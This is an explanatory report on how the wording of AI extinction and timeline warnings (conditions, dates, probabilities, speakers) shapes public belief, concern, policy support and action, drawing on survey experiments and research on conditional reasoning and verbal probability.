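# How the wording of AI timelines and extinction warnings affects what the public believes and does

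## The parts of a warning and the ways it can persuade

Public warnings about artificial intelligence range from forecasts of lost jobs to the claim that AI could kill everyone. The most serious warnings are about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. They describe it as an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The subject reached a wide public in May 2023, when scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. It reached one again in September 2026, when a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

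People who agree about the danger word it very differently. Some say that extinction will follow if anyone builds a superintelligence. Others put a percentage on the risk over the next ten years, or ask governments to make the risk a priority without giving a figure. Researchers have long tested whether such choices matter to an audience in warnings about climate, weather, health and disasters, but they have only begun to test them in warnings about AI.

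### Six parts

A warning can have up to six parts, and most lack at least one.

- The condition is an "if": something that has to happen first. A claim with one is a conditional claim. A claim without one is unconditional, though it can still be uncertain. When the "if" is about what people do ("on the present course", "unless governments act"), it is a policy condition.
- The outcome is the harm itself, such as extinction, loss of control or unemployment.
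- The date is when the harm should come. Some speakers give a time window instead, such as "within ten years".
- The probability can be a number, a word like "could", or flat certainty. People in the field call their own figure for an AI catastrophe their p(doom).
- The remedy is what anyone could do about it.
- The speaker is whoever stands behind the claim.

Four well-known warnings show how much the mixture varies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains one that is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It gives no date or probability. Strictly, it is a claim about priorities and not about the future, so a scientist who puts the risk at one per cent and another who puts it at fifty could both sign it. Much of its persuasive force comes from its signatories, who include Geoffrey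 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is close to the opposite, since it states a condition and an outcome with no hedge. Inside the book, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) state a narrower condition. If the builder uses "anything remotely like current techniques" and something like today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They give no date in that sentence, and they add that people can still prevent superintelligence from being built. Their view of the timing is a separate claim, so a reader can accept the conditional warning and reject the timing, or the reverse. In *The Problem*, an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable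 than any human were still two decades away.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put a date in the title of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of AI development with two alternative endings, which they called "one of many possible futures." Their opening prediction covers a longer period than the title suggests. They wrote that "the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will be enormous", greater than that of the Industrial Revolution. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. A year can be the most likely one even when the chance of arrival by the end of it is below half, but someone who knows only the title can't tell that 2027 was this kind of estimate.

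In September 2026, Evan Hubinger gave both a probability and a time frame for AI killing all humans. Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, was answering his colleague Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, gives the same words with the symbol spelled out. Hubinger attached no condition to the figure, so taken literally it already allows for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence in those ten years. He also offered no remedy, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.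 Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon's post lacked a remedy too.

| Warning | Condition | Outcome | Date or window | Probability | Remedy | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement | None | Extinction | None | None ("risk") | "Mitigating", no measure named | Scientists and company heads |
| Title by Yudkowsky and Soares | Anyone builds it | Everyone dies | None | Certain | Implied: do not build it | Two long-standing critics of AI development |
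| *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues | None in the opening prediction | Change greater than the Industrial Revolution | 2027 in the title, a decade in the text | "Best guess" | None; the aim is accuracy | Forecasters, one formerly at OpenAI |
| Hubinger's remark | None | All humans killed | Ten years | Over 10% | None | Safety researcher at Anthropic |

A warning can lose or gain parts as people repeat it. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030. Hubinger called him correct but then used a window that runs to 2036. A day later, the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to "10%", and the page's summary added a policy condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in the post as Axios quoted it.

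Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, worded his warning differently in the same week. Axios quotes him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and adding, "If that happens then most people could die." His warning has two successive conditions but no date or number. It's hard to say whether Christiano was more or less worried than Hubinger.

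### Belief, concern, policy support, action

A warning can affect belief, concern, policy support or action without affecting all four, so it matters which one a researcher measured. Belief is what people think will happen and how likely they think it is. Concern is how worried they say they are. Policy support is agreement with a named measure, such as regulation, a pause or job retraining. Action is something that takes time or effort, even a little, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or attending a march.

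Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, measured three separate beliefs about each harm: whether AI was capable of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Their American respondents rated existential risks well below present-day harms such as bias and misinformation on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. The wording of a question can also affect the beliefs people report. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10 per cent when the question specified humans losing control of AI, even though adding that condition can't make the outcome more likely.

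People can believe that something is likely without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken around the start of June 2026. In it, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. The title's "don't care" is probably too strong, since a voter can worry about AI and worry more about prices. People can also easily tell a pollster that something is "likely" without having thought about it much.

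Concern also does not always turn into policy support. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave American adults messages about AI taking jobs and compared them with people who read no such message. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the messages taken together raised concern about unemployment but did not change views on basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Someone who fears for their job may still dislike basic income, or doubt that the government would run it well. A message also has few people left to win over when most already favour a measure. For example, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post on AI campaigning, reports that 89 per cent of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers.

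Action is the hardest step to measure with surveys. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) compares an October 2025 poll, in which 53 per cent of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, with the largest AI safety protest up to February 2026, which drew about 300 people. The comparison is loose because the poll was American, the march was in London, and few people march about anything. Asking people to take a small but real action gives better evidence. The forum post describes a trial by the research group Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms, and over a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. When the trial ranked the harms by how willing people were to act on them, job loss came only in the middle, although in many surveys it is the AI harm people mention first.

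### How a survey experiment works

The simplest way to test a warning is to question people before and after they hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at a talk that Soares gave at Harvard about the book. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average probability given for extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. (Respondents were to assume that AI companies carried on "largely unimpeded".) But the audience had chosen to come, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may feel some pressure to agree. Without a comparison group, we can't know how much of the rise the arguments produced, and since everyone heard the same talk, we can't tell which wording worked.

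A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning respondents to groups at random. Each group reads a different message, except for a control group, which usually reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the messages. Researchers compare the group that read a message with the control group to see whether the message had any effect. To see whether the wording mattered, they compare groups that read two different messages, which should differ in only one part.

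Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

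Scale points are awkward to compare across studies, since one researcher uses five points and another ten. The common yardstick is the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers:

effect in SDs = (average of the message group − average of the control group) ÷ SD of the answers

Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation (SD) on that five-point scale was 1 point. The effect would then be 0.28 SD. If answers followed a bell curve, the average reader of the existential headlines would score higher than about 61% of the control group. That is a real shift, but the two groups' answers would still mostly overlap.

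Hoes and Gilardi also preregistered their 69 hypotheses and their methods, filing them before they collected the answers. This stops researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting only the one that came out. At the usual threshold, chance alone produces a "significant" result one time in twenty, so about three of the 69 would pass even if no headline had any effect. They therefore corrected for the number of tests, and some results were no longer significant. On a ten-point version of the capability question, for example, the existential headlines had an apparent effect of 0.31 points, but the correction raised the probability of a gap that large arising by chance from 4 to 25 per cent.

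A result like that is "not significant", which does not mean that the message had no effect. If an experiment with 100 people per group finds a difference of 0.02 SD, the data are compatible with true effects from roughly −0.26 to 0.30 SD, so the message might have had a sizeable effect in either direction. With 5,000 per group, the same difference gives a range of about −0.02 to 0.06 SD, which rules out a sizeable effect. Menon and Zhang had 2,440 respondents in four groups. If the groups were equal, the margin of error for comparing any two would be around 0.11 SD either way, enough to rule out a large effect of the date but not a small one.

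*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a change in style alone affects how readers see AI. Participants read the same articles about AI either with human-like language ("how they think") or without it. The study used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and so can provide evidence for "no effect" as well as for an effect. A Bayes factor close to 1 is inconclusive. The evidence favoured no difference on twelve of thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other.

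A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as much worse and had less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace workers stayed about the same. The data were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI changed, which is odd given what they had just read. Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text is about may matter more than its style. That seems right for human-like language, but adding an "if" or a date changes the speaker's claim as well as the style.

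### What researchers have tried on AI messages

Experimenters have mainly varied two of the six parts in messages about AI, the date and the outcome. Menon and Zhang varied the date (2026, 2030 or 2060), but their messages were about jobs, not extinction. Hoes and Gilardi varied the outcome in headlines, and the Social Change Lab trial and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also varied it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 respondents, and several of its authors work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation.

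The evidence on the other wording choices comes mostly from research on warnings about climate, weather, health and disasters. Researchers in these fields have studied whether an "if" weakens a warning, whether "ten per cent" alarms people more than "could", how people interpret a ten-year window compared with a fifty-year one, how a missed date affects trust, and when a frightening warning also needs to offer a remedy. Some of their findings may carry over to AI. But people who hear a storm forecast have usually lived through storms, and they learn within days whether the forecaster was right.

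## What an "if" claims and how people hear it

"AI will kill everyone" and "if anyone builds a superintelligence, it will kill everyone" are different claims, though they can sound like a blunt and a careful version of the same warning. Someone who thinks nobody will ever build a superintelligence can accept the second and reject the first.

Someone who says "if A, then B" takes no position on whether A will happen, but can still be very sure that B would follow. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", for example, has no hedge. An unconditional claim can be more tentative, as in "there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone".

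An "if" can name the event that sets off the harm ("if anyone builds a superintelligence") or a policy condition ("if nothing is done"). The two overlap somewhat, since building a superintelligence is also a choice, and for the head of an AI company it is a question of policy. But "if anyone builds it" leaves open whether the danger will ever arise, while "if nothing is done" leaves open whether people will respond to it. Policy conditions also tend to be vaguer, since "nothing" could mean no treaty, no new laws or no safety research.

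### One set of beliefs, several figures

Suppose a scientist thinks that, on the present course, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence this century. She also thinks that if someone does, there is a 20 per cent chance that it kills everyone. To keep the sum simple, assume that AI can't cause extinction in any other way. Then, reading the upright bar as "given that":

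P(extinction) = P(built) × P(extinction | built) = 50% × 20% = 10%

Suppose governments sign a treaty that halves the chance of anyone building a superintelligence. The risk of extinction falls to 25% × 20% = 5%. The conditional figure stays at 20 per cent, because the treaty has made a superintelligence less likely without making it safer. Safety research could also bring the risk down to 5 per cent, by halving the conditional figure instead (50% × 10%). A real treaty might well affect both numbers. It could give safety researchers more time, or it could lead developers to work in secret and take less care.

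The 10 per cent still depends on a policy condition, "on the present course". If the scientist thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a treaty, her overall figure is 60% × 10% + 40% × 5% = 8%. She could honestly say any of the following.

| Sentence | Figure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "If anyone builds a superintelligence, there is a one in five chance that it kills everyone." | 20% | Someone builds it |
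| "On the present course, there is a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone." | 10% | No treaty |
| "With a treaty, the chance would be one in twenty." | 5% | A treaty |
| "There is an 8 per cent chance that AI kills everyone." | 8% | None |
| "AI probably won't kill everyone." | 92% | None |

Someone who heard the top sentence on Monday and the bottom one on Tuesday might well conclude that the scientist had changed her mind.

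Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of extinction if someone builds a superintelligence close to 100 per cent. On that view, the overall risk of extinction is about equal to the chance that someone builds one, so reducing the risk depends almost entirely on preventing that. But the full sentence in their book, which Lawfare quotes, applies only if the builder uses something like current techniques and understanding. A reader might put the chance of extinction at 95 per cent with current techniques and 10 per cent with much better ones, and think there is a 70 per cent chance that the builder uses current ones. Her figure for "if anyone builds it" would then be 70% × 95% + 30% × 10%, or about 70 per cent. She would more or less agree with the sentence in the book but think the title goes too far.

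When people in the field give a p(doom), they often leave out the condition. Isaac King's forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several things the term can mean, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives. King argues that these could have wildly different probabilities. People also differ in whether their figures allow for the chance that companies or governments change course.

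Listeners can't convert an unconditional figure into a conditional one, or the reverse, without knowing how likely the speaker thinks the condition is. For example, Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" within the next decade fits different conditional figures, even assuming that nothing weaker than a superintelligence could kill everyone. If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds one in that time, his conditional figure is over 20 per cent. If he thinks the chance is 90 per cent, it only has to be over 11 per cent.

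### A survey with a policy condition

The survey at Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026 shows how much a policy condition can affect a headline number. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that outsiders would mostly not interfere with AI companies. The average answer rose by only about 6 points during the event, but the median rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The size of that jump is partly due to the answer format. Respondents chose among seven bands, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, and the median is the midpoint of the band that the middle person chose, so the smallest possible rise from 50 was 20 points. Of the 89 respondents, 61 per cent did not change their answer. Most of the changes came from people who were newer to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their figure and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two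 lowered their figure and none raised it.

The survey had no control group, and the speaker was a co-author. But after he talked for about 13 minutes, Kestin spent about 35 minutes drawing out his arguments and putting counterarguments to him, so the event was not entirely one-sided.

The condition also makes the 70 per cent easy to misquote. An attendee might give that answer but think there is a 50 per cent chance that governments step in, and put the risk at 10 per cent if they do. Her overall figure would be 50% × 70% + 50% × 10% = 40%. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which had no such condition and produced a median answer of 5 per cent. They acknowledge that the added words may have raised their figures, though people who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title probably also differ from AI researchers.

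Everyone in the room answered the same question, so the survey can't show whether the "if" made a difference. It suggests that people can agree on priorities without agreeing on the odds. Before the event, 43 per cent of respondents put the risk below 40 per cent, yet 93 per cent of the whole group agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which contains no condition or number.

### How people judge an "if"

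In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A happens and B does not. This rule gives odd results. With the scientist's figures, the chance that someone builds a superintelligence and humanity survives is 50% × 80% = 40%, so "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" has a 60 per cent chance of being true. A treaty that made building less likely would raise that to 80 per cent.

Psychologists have found that people don't use the rule from elementary logic to judge how probable an "if" statement is. In *Conditionals and conditional probability*, Evans, Handley and Over (2003) told participants how often each combination of A and B occurred and asked how probable "if A, then B" was. Half the participants gave the probability of B given A, which would be 20 per cent in the scientist's case. Most of the others gave the probability that A and B both happen, which would be 10 per cent.

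In *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, Nakamura, Shao and colleagues (2018) showed participants seven chips: three square and black, one square and white, two round and black, and one round and white. They asked how likely it was that "if the chip is square, then it is black". The answer is three in four if you consider only the square chips, and three in seven if you work out the chance that a chip is both square and black. In an earlier French study of the same kind, over 60 per cent of participants considered only the square chips, and about 15 per cent gave the chance of a chip being both square and black. Nakamura and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese students were more inclined to take all the chips into account, especially when the sentence was a bet.

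People who count all the cases in effect hear "if" as "and". To them, the book's title means that someone will build it and everyone will die, so they will reject that claim if they think superintelligence is centuries away. A speaker can't avoid an argument about timelines with these people by saying "if".

A warning about AI probably has few such listeners. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the "and" answers disappear with everyday sentences such as "If global warming continues, then Hamburg will be flooded". *The probability of causal conditionals* (Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments on sentences in which A would cause B. How likely people thought B was, given A, was by far the best predictor of how probable they found the whole sentence. How likely they thought A was mattered much less. The review *Probability Logic* (2019) reports that the probability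 of B given A is also the best predictor for several other kinds of conditional, including ones about what would happen "if A were the case".

Later work used sentences much like policy warnings. Sikorski, van Dongen and Sprenger (2024), in *Causal Conditionals, Tendency Causal Claims and Statistical Relevance*, asked people about claims such as "If alcohol consumption is made illegal, then the crime rate will decline", over a five-year period. In their first experiment, 56 people judged 19 such claims true or false. The probability people gave the outcome, assuming the condition, explained about 48 per cent of the variation in their verdicts, and between 19 and 62 per cent in four follow-ups.

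Sikorski and colleagues also found that people hold an "if" sentence to a higher standard than a statement about causes. Most people accept that smoking causes lung cancer, but "if one smokes, one will get lung cancer" seems false, because most smokers don't. When people in the first experiment accepted that one thing would cause another, they still rejected the matching "if" sentence 17 per cent of the time.

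A reader who sees a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone thinks that building one would be extremely dangerous. She would probably still call Yudkowsky and Soares's claim "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" false, because she expects people to survive. The "if" means that they don't have to argue about whether or when anyone will build it, but it doesn't help persuade readers who doubt that everyone would die. Those readers would find "could kill everyone" much easier to accept.

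### Hearing "only if"

People often take an "if" to mean more than it strictly does. In 1971, the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described this effect with what is now the standard example, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" (recounted by von Fintel (2001) in *Conditional Strengthening*). Most listeners gather that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn. Geis and Zwicky called this an "invited inference". It doesn't follow logically, and a speaker can easily cancel it. In *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, Cariani and Rips imagine that the speaker has just offered five dollars for tidying a room as well, so mowing is no longer the only way to earn the money.

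How often people hear "if" as "only if" seems to depend on the question they think the speaker is answering. In *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, Evcen, Bale and Barner showed 98 people videos of a woman, Mary, who listened through headphones to the sounds of three buttons. Whatever another character then asked her, Mary answered that if you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking. The participants had to say whether the orange button also played a dog barking. Mary hadn't told them, so the literal answer was "can't tell". When the question had been which of the buttons would play a dog sound, about 65 per cent of answers were "no", meaning that people had heard "only the blue button". When it had been what would happen if someone pressed the blue button, 22 per cent of answers were "no", and when it had been a vague question about what the buttons would do, 29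 per cent were. In another experiment, people drew the inference more often if Mary had tried all three buttons than if she had tried only two.

Cariani and Rips got mostly negative results from seven experiments. In one scenario, Mary says that if John understood chapter 5, he did well on the test. Participants were no more likely to hear "only if" when she was listing all the ways he could have done well than when she was listing what would follow from his understanding the chapter. This may be because people can easily think of other ways to do well on a test, such as a lucky guess, whereas with the buttons they knew only what Mary told them.

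Readers who take the "if" in the book's title to mean "only if" will think it also says that if nobody builds it, AI won't kill everyone. Many probably do, since few could name another way for AI to kill everyone. The scientist's sum assumes the same thing for simplicity, and if the assumption is wrong, the treaty does less good. Suppose that in a world without superintelligence there is still a 2 per cent chance that weaker AI leads to extinction, perhaps because someone uses it to make a biological weapon. The risk is then 10% + 50% × 2% = 11% on the present course and 5% + 75% × 2% = 6.5% with the treaty, so the treaty no longer halves the risk.

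The inference is more worrying when the "if" is a policy condition. Someone who hears "if governments do nothing, AI could kill us all" may gather that any government action, even a weak law, would keep us safe. Christiano's warning about building superintelligence "without more robust alignment" has a similar problem, because it leaves open how much more robust would be enough.

Cariani and Rips also cite studies in which people more readily took "if" to mean "only if" in promises and threats than in ordinary statements. That makes sense, because a threat is pointless if the speaker plans to carry it out regardless. A warning about AI has the same form as a threat, but the speaker doesn't control the outcome, so the finding may not apply to such warnings.

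### Supposing something can make it seem likelier

People seem to judge a claim of the form "if A, then B" by supposing that A is true and asking how likely B would then be. Supposing A, even briefly, may change what they believe.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record were no different. Asking students to also explain the imagined event had no additional effect.

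Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews many such studies and argues that people can become more confident in a hypothesis without imagining it. Any task that makes them treat it as true, even briefly, is enough, because they stop looking for alternatives. Imagining an outcome can also affect behaviour. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, describe a study in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

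If this applies to AI, readers of "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may come to think it more likely that someone will build a superintelligence, because they have to suppose that someone does. But readers of "AI will kill everyone" also have to imagine AI killing everyone, so it's unclear which wording would raise belief more.

Sherman and colleagues argue that trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if people struggle to picture it. Most people can picture an election victory, but far fewer can picture how a computer program would kill eight billion people, and a one-line warning doesn't help them. This may be an argument for detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*, whatever one thinks of the dates in them.

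### Does an "if" persuade better?

There is a natural argument that people who warn about AI should prefer conditional wording. It has four premises:

1. A speaker who says "if" commits to less than one who makes a flat prediction.
2. Audiences notice this and find the speaker more credible.
3. The "if" also tells them that the outcome depends on a choice.
4. People who trust the speaker and see a choice are more willing to support a policy or to act.

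The AI experiments described earlier varied the date, harm or style of a message but not its condition, so the evidence on these premises is indirect.

An "if" commits the speaker to less than a flat prediction does. A prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2035 can be checked in 2036, but the book's title has no deadline. An "if" can still come with a more alarming number, as it did for the scientist, whose conditional figure was 20 per cent and whose unconditional one was 8 per cent. "Everyone dies" is also a very strong claim, with or without a condition.

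It is less clear whether audiences give the speaker credit for the "if". In the French chip study, over half of participants said that "if the chip is square, then it is black" was neither true nor false when the chip turned out to be round. That result favours a cautious speaker, but 28 per cent called the sentence false. People like them might count the warning as a failure if nobody had built a superintelligence after twenty years, even if the warning was part of the reason. Others may distrust a claim that nobody can check until it is too late.

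Yudkowsky, at least, doesn't seem to have wanted the title to sound moderate. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Albergotti (2025) quotes him as saying that "humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist". He accepted that the message might put some people off but thought someone "just has to say what's actually happening".

The idea that an "if" shows people a choice relies on the "only if" inference, which Evcen and colleagues found depends heavily on the question being asked. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is close to an instruction when the public is asking how to survive AI, but just bad news when people are asking what a superintelligence would do. The word "anyone" makes clear that a ban would have to cover every country, but it may also leave readers feeling that no single government, let alone a single voter, can do much. Whether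 a sense of choice then leads to action depends on efficacy.

The argument is plausible against flat predictions like "AI will kill us by 2035", but much weaker against "there is a 10 per cent chance", which is also modest and hard to refute. A good experiment would compare both wordings with an "if" version. An honest speaker's numbers change when the condition does, so if one group reads "20 per cent if anyone builds it" and another reads "8 per cent", the researchers can't tell whether the "if" or the number made the difference. To separate the two, they could give some groups the same number with and without the "if", or use no numbers at all.

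### When the "if" gets lost

Even a well-chosen condition only protects a speaker if other people repeat it. In two well-known cases from outside AI, they often didn't.

RCP8.5 is one of four scenarios that climate researchers developed around 2011 so that different teams could run their models on the same assumptions. The 8.5 is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. The scenario has no climate policy, but in it the population also grows fast, technology improves slowly and coal use expands hugely. Its designers placed it near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios and did not offer it as a forecast. Many scientists, officials and journalists nonetheless called it "business as usual". In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading. They thought the world was heading for about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly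 5°C in RCP8.5.

People replaced "if the world has no climate policy and burns far more coal" with "if we carry on as we are", which sounds similar but is much more likely to come true. The damage to credibility came later. In May 2025 a White House executive order on scientific standards cited federal agencies' reliance on RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. The order's critics raised many objections to its motives, but climate scientists had made a similar complaint about the use of RCP8.5 five years before.

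In the other case, which moved much faster, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published estimates of deaths from Covid-19 on 16 March 2020. If nobody took any control measures or changed their behaviour, which the team called unlikely, about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The same report gave far lower figures for strict measures. A week later, Britain went into lockdown. On 25 March, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths would probably stay below 20,000, and some commentators announced that he had slashed his forecast from half a million. Ferguson replied that his assessment of the virus had not changed. The higher figure assumed no control measures, while the lower one assumed strict measures, which the government had just adopted.

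Critics could fairly fault him for the 20,000 figure, which was far too low, but not for the conditional figure of 510,000, because Britain never tried doing nothing. The conditional figure hurt his reputation, but it also seems to have helped change policy, since many accounts credit it with speeding up the lockdown. The argument for conditional wording doesn't allow for both effects occurring together.

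Journalists could print Imperial's "half a million deaths" without the condition because the number made sense by itself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is harder to quote without its condition, which is half of the title. A p(doom) is more like the Imperial figure, since it can easily be quoted alone. The scientist who thinks "20 per cent if anyone builds it" should expect to read that she gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of extinction, and might do better to give her overall estimate of 8 per cent at the same time.

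## Certain, possible or ten per cent: stating how likely it is

Whether or not speakers use an "if", they still have to choose how sure to sound, which gives four combinations.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | "If anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die." | "If anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone could die." |
| Unconditional | "AI will kill everyone." | "There is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by 2036." |

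The date matters too, since 10 per cent by 2036 is a stronger claim than 10 per cent ever.

### What people hear in "likely", "could" and "will"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its authors a fixed scale of words for stating probability. "Very likely" means at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66, "unlikely" at most 33 and "very unlikely" at most 10 (Teigen, 2022, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*).

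Readers don't interpret the IPCC's probability terms as its scale defines them. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people what probabilities they thought the terms meant. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people gave figures that were too low for the high terms and too high for the low ones. The figures for different terms overlapped a great deal, and some were in the wrong order. Showing people the scale helped only slightly.

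Experts disagree about these words as well. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports a study in Scotland in which some members of the public took "likely" to mean less than 10 per cent and others took it to mean 100. Of 19 professional forecasters, ten took it to mean 50 per cent or less, and the lowest answer was that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some forecasters may think even a 10 per cent chance of setting off an avalanche is high. An AI researcher could easily call extinction "likely" for the same reason, and most readers would misunderstand.

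On the IPCC's scale, a 20 per cent chance that AI kills everyone would be "unlikely". That is accurate but odd as a warning, because the word makes readers think of the event not happening. Teigen explains that "it is possible" draws attention to an event happening and "it is doubtful" to its not happening, even when the speaker has the same probability in mind. Numbers can have the same effect, as when "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd and "less than 200" a poor turnout. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" therefore sounds more worrying than "less than 20 per cent" would, though both might be true, and the headline that shortened it to "10%" made it less alarming.

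"Will" and "could" also affect which outcome people think of. Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova, in *Verbal Probabilities*, described laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours and asked which durations were "certain" and which were "possible". People chose low values for "certain" and high values, which few batteries reached, for "possible". Juanchich and colleagues recount that in similar tasks, people chose the minimum for what "will" happen, though only 5 to 10 per cent of cases were that low. That choice is understandable, because a battery that lasts three hours has also lasted an hour and a half. For "unlikely", people chose values above the maximum, which had never occurred.

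Extinction either happens or doesn't, so these results carry over only loosely. But the scientist who puts the risk at 8 per cent should probably avoid "unlikely", because some listeners will take it to mean "never". "Could" might have the opposite effect and make the risk sound too likely, even though it commits her only to a probability above zero. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that people thought predictions of what "can" happen were both extreme and probable. Filkukova and Teigen, in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, found that people thought the side effects a product "can" have were more common than its intended benefits. Experienced listeners, however, may discount "could" as the worst case.

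Listeners may also suspect that a speaker is softening bad news. Teigen gives the example of doctors who call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and says that patients often see through this. People who hear an AI company's employee say "could" may likewise infer a higher probability than the word suggests.

A number avoids most of these problems. According to Teigen, listeners generally prefer numbers, though speakers prefer words. But a number also suggests that someone has measured or calculated something, and estimates of extinction from AI are mostly personal judgements. Budescu and Thomas Wallsten have proposed that an estimate should be only as precise as the knowledge behind it, and that a speaker loses credibility by giving an exact figure for something nobody can calculate. By that rule, "somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent" is better than "12 per cent".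 Saying "I think", as Hubinger did, also helps because it shows whose judgement the estimate is.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many scientists and officials worry that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. A control group saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

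The sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.75 SD and trust in the people who wrote the report by 0.28 SD. The range had no significant effect on either. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments, the range did reduce trust in the figure slightly, by 0.15 SD, compared with 0.55 SD for the sentence. The sentence also reduced trust in the source by 0.21 SD, while the range hardly changed it.

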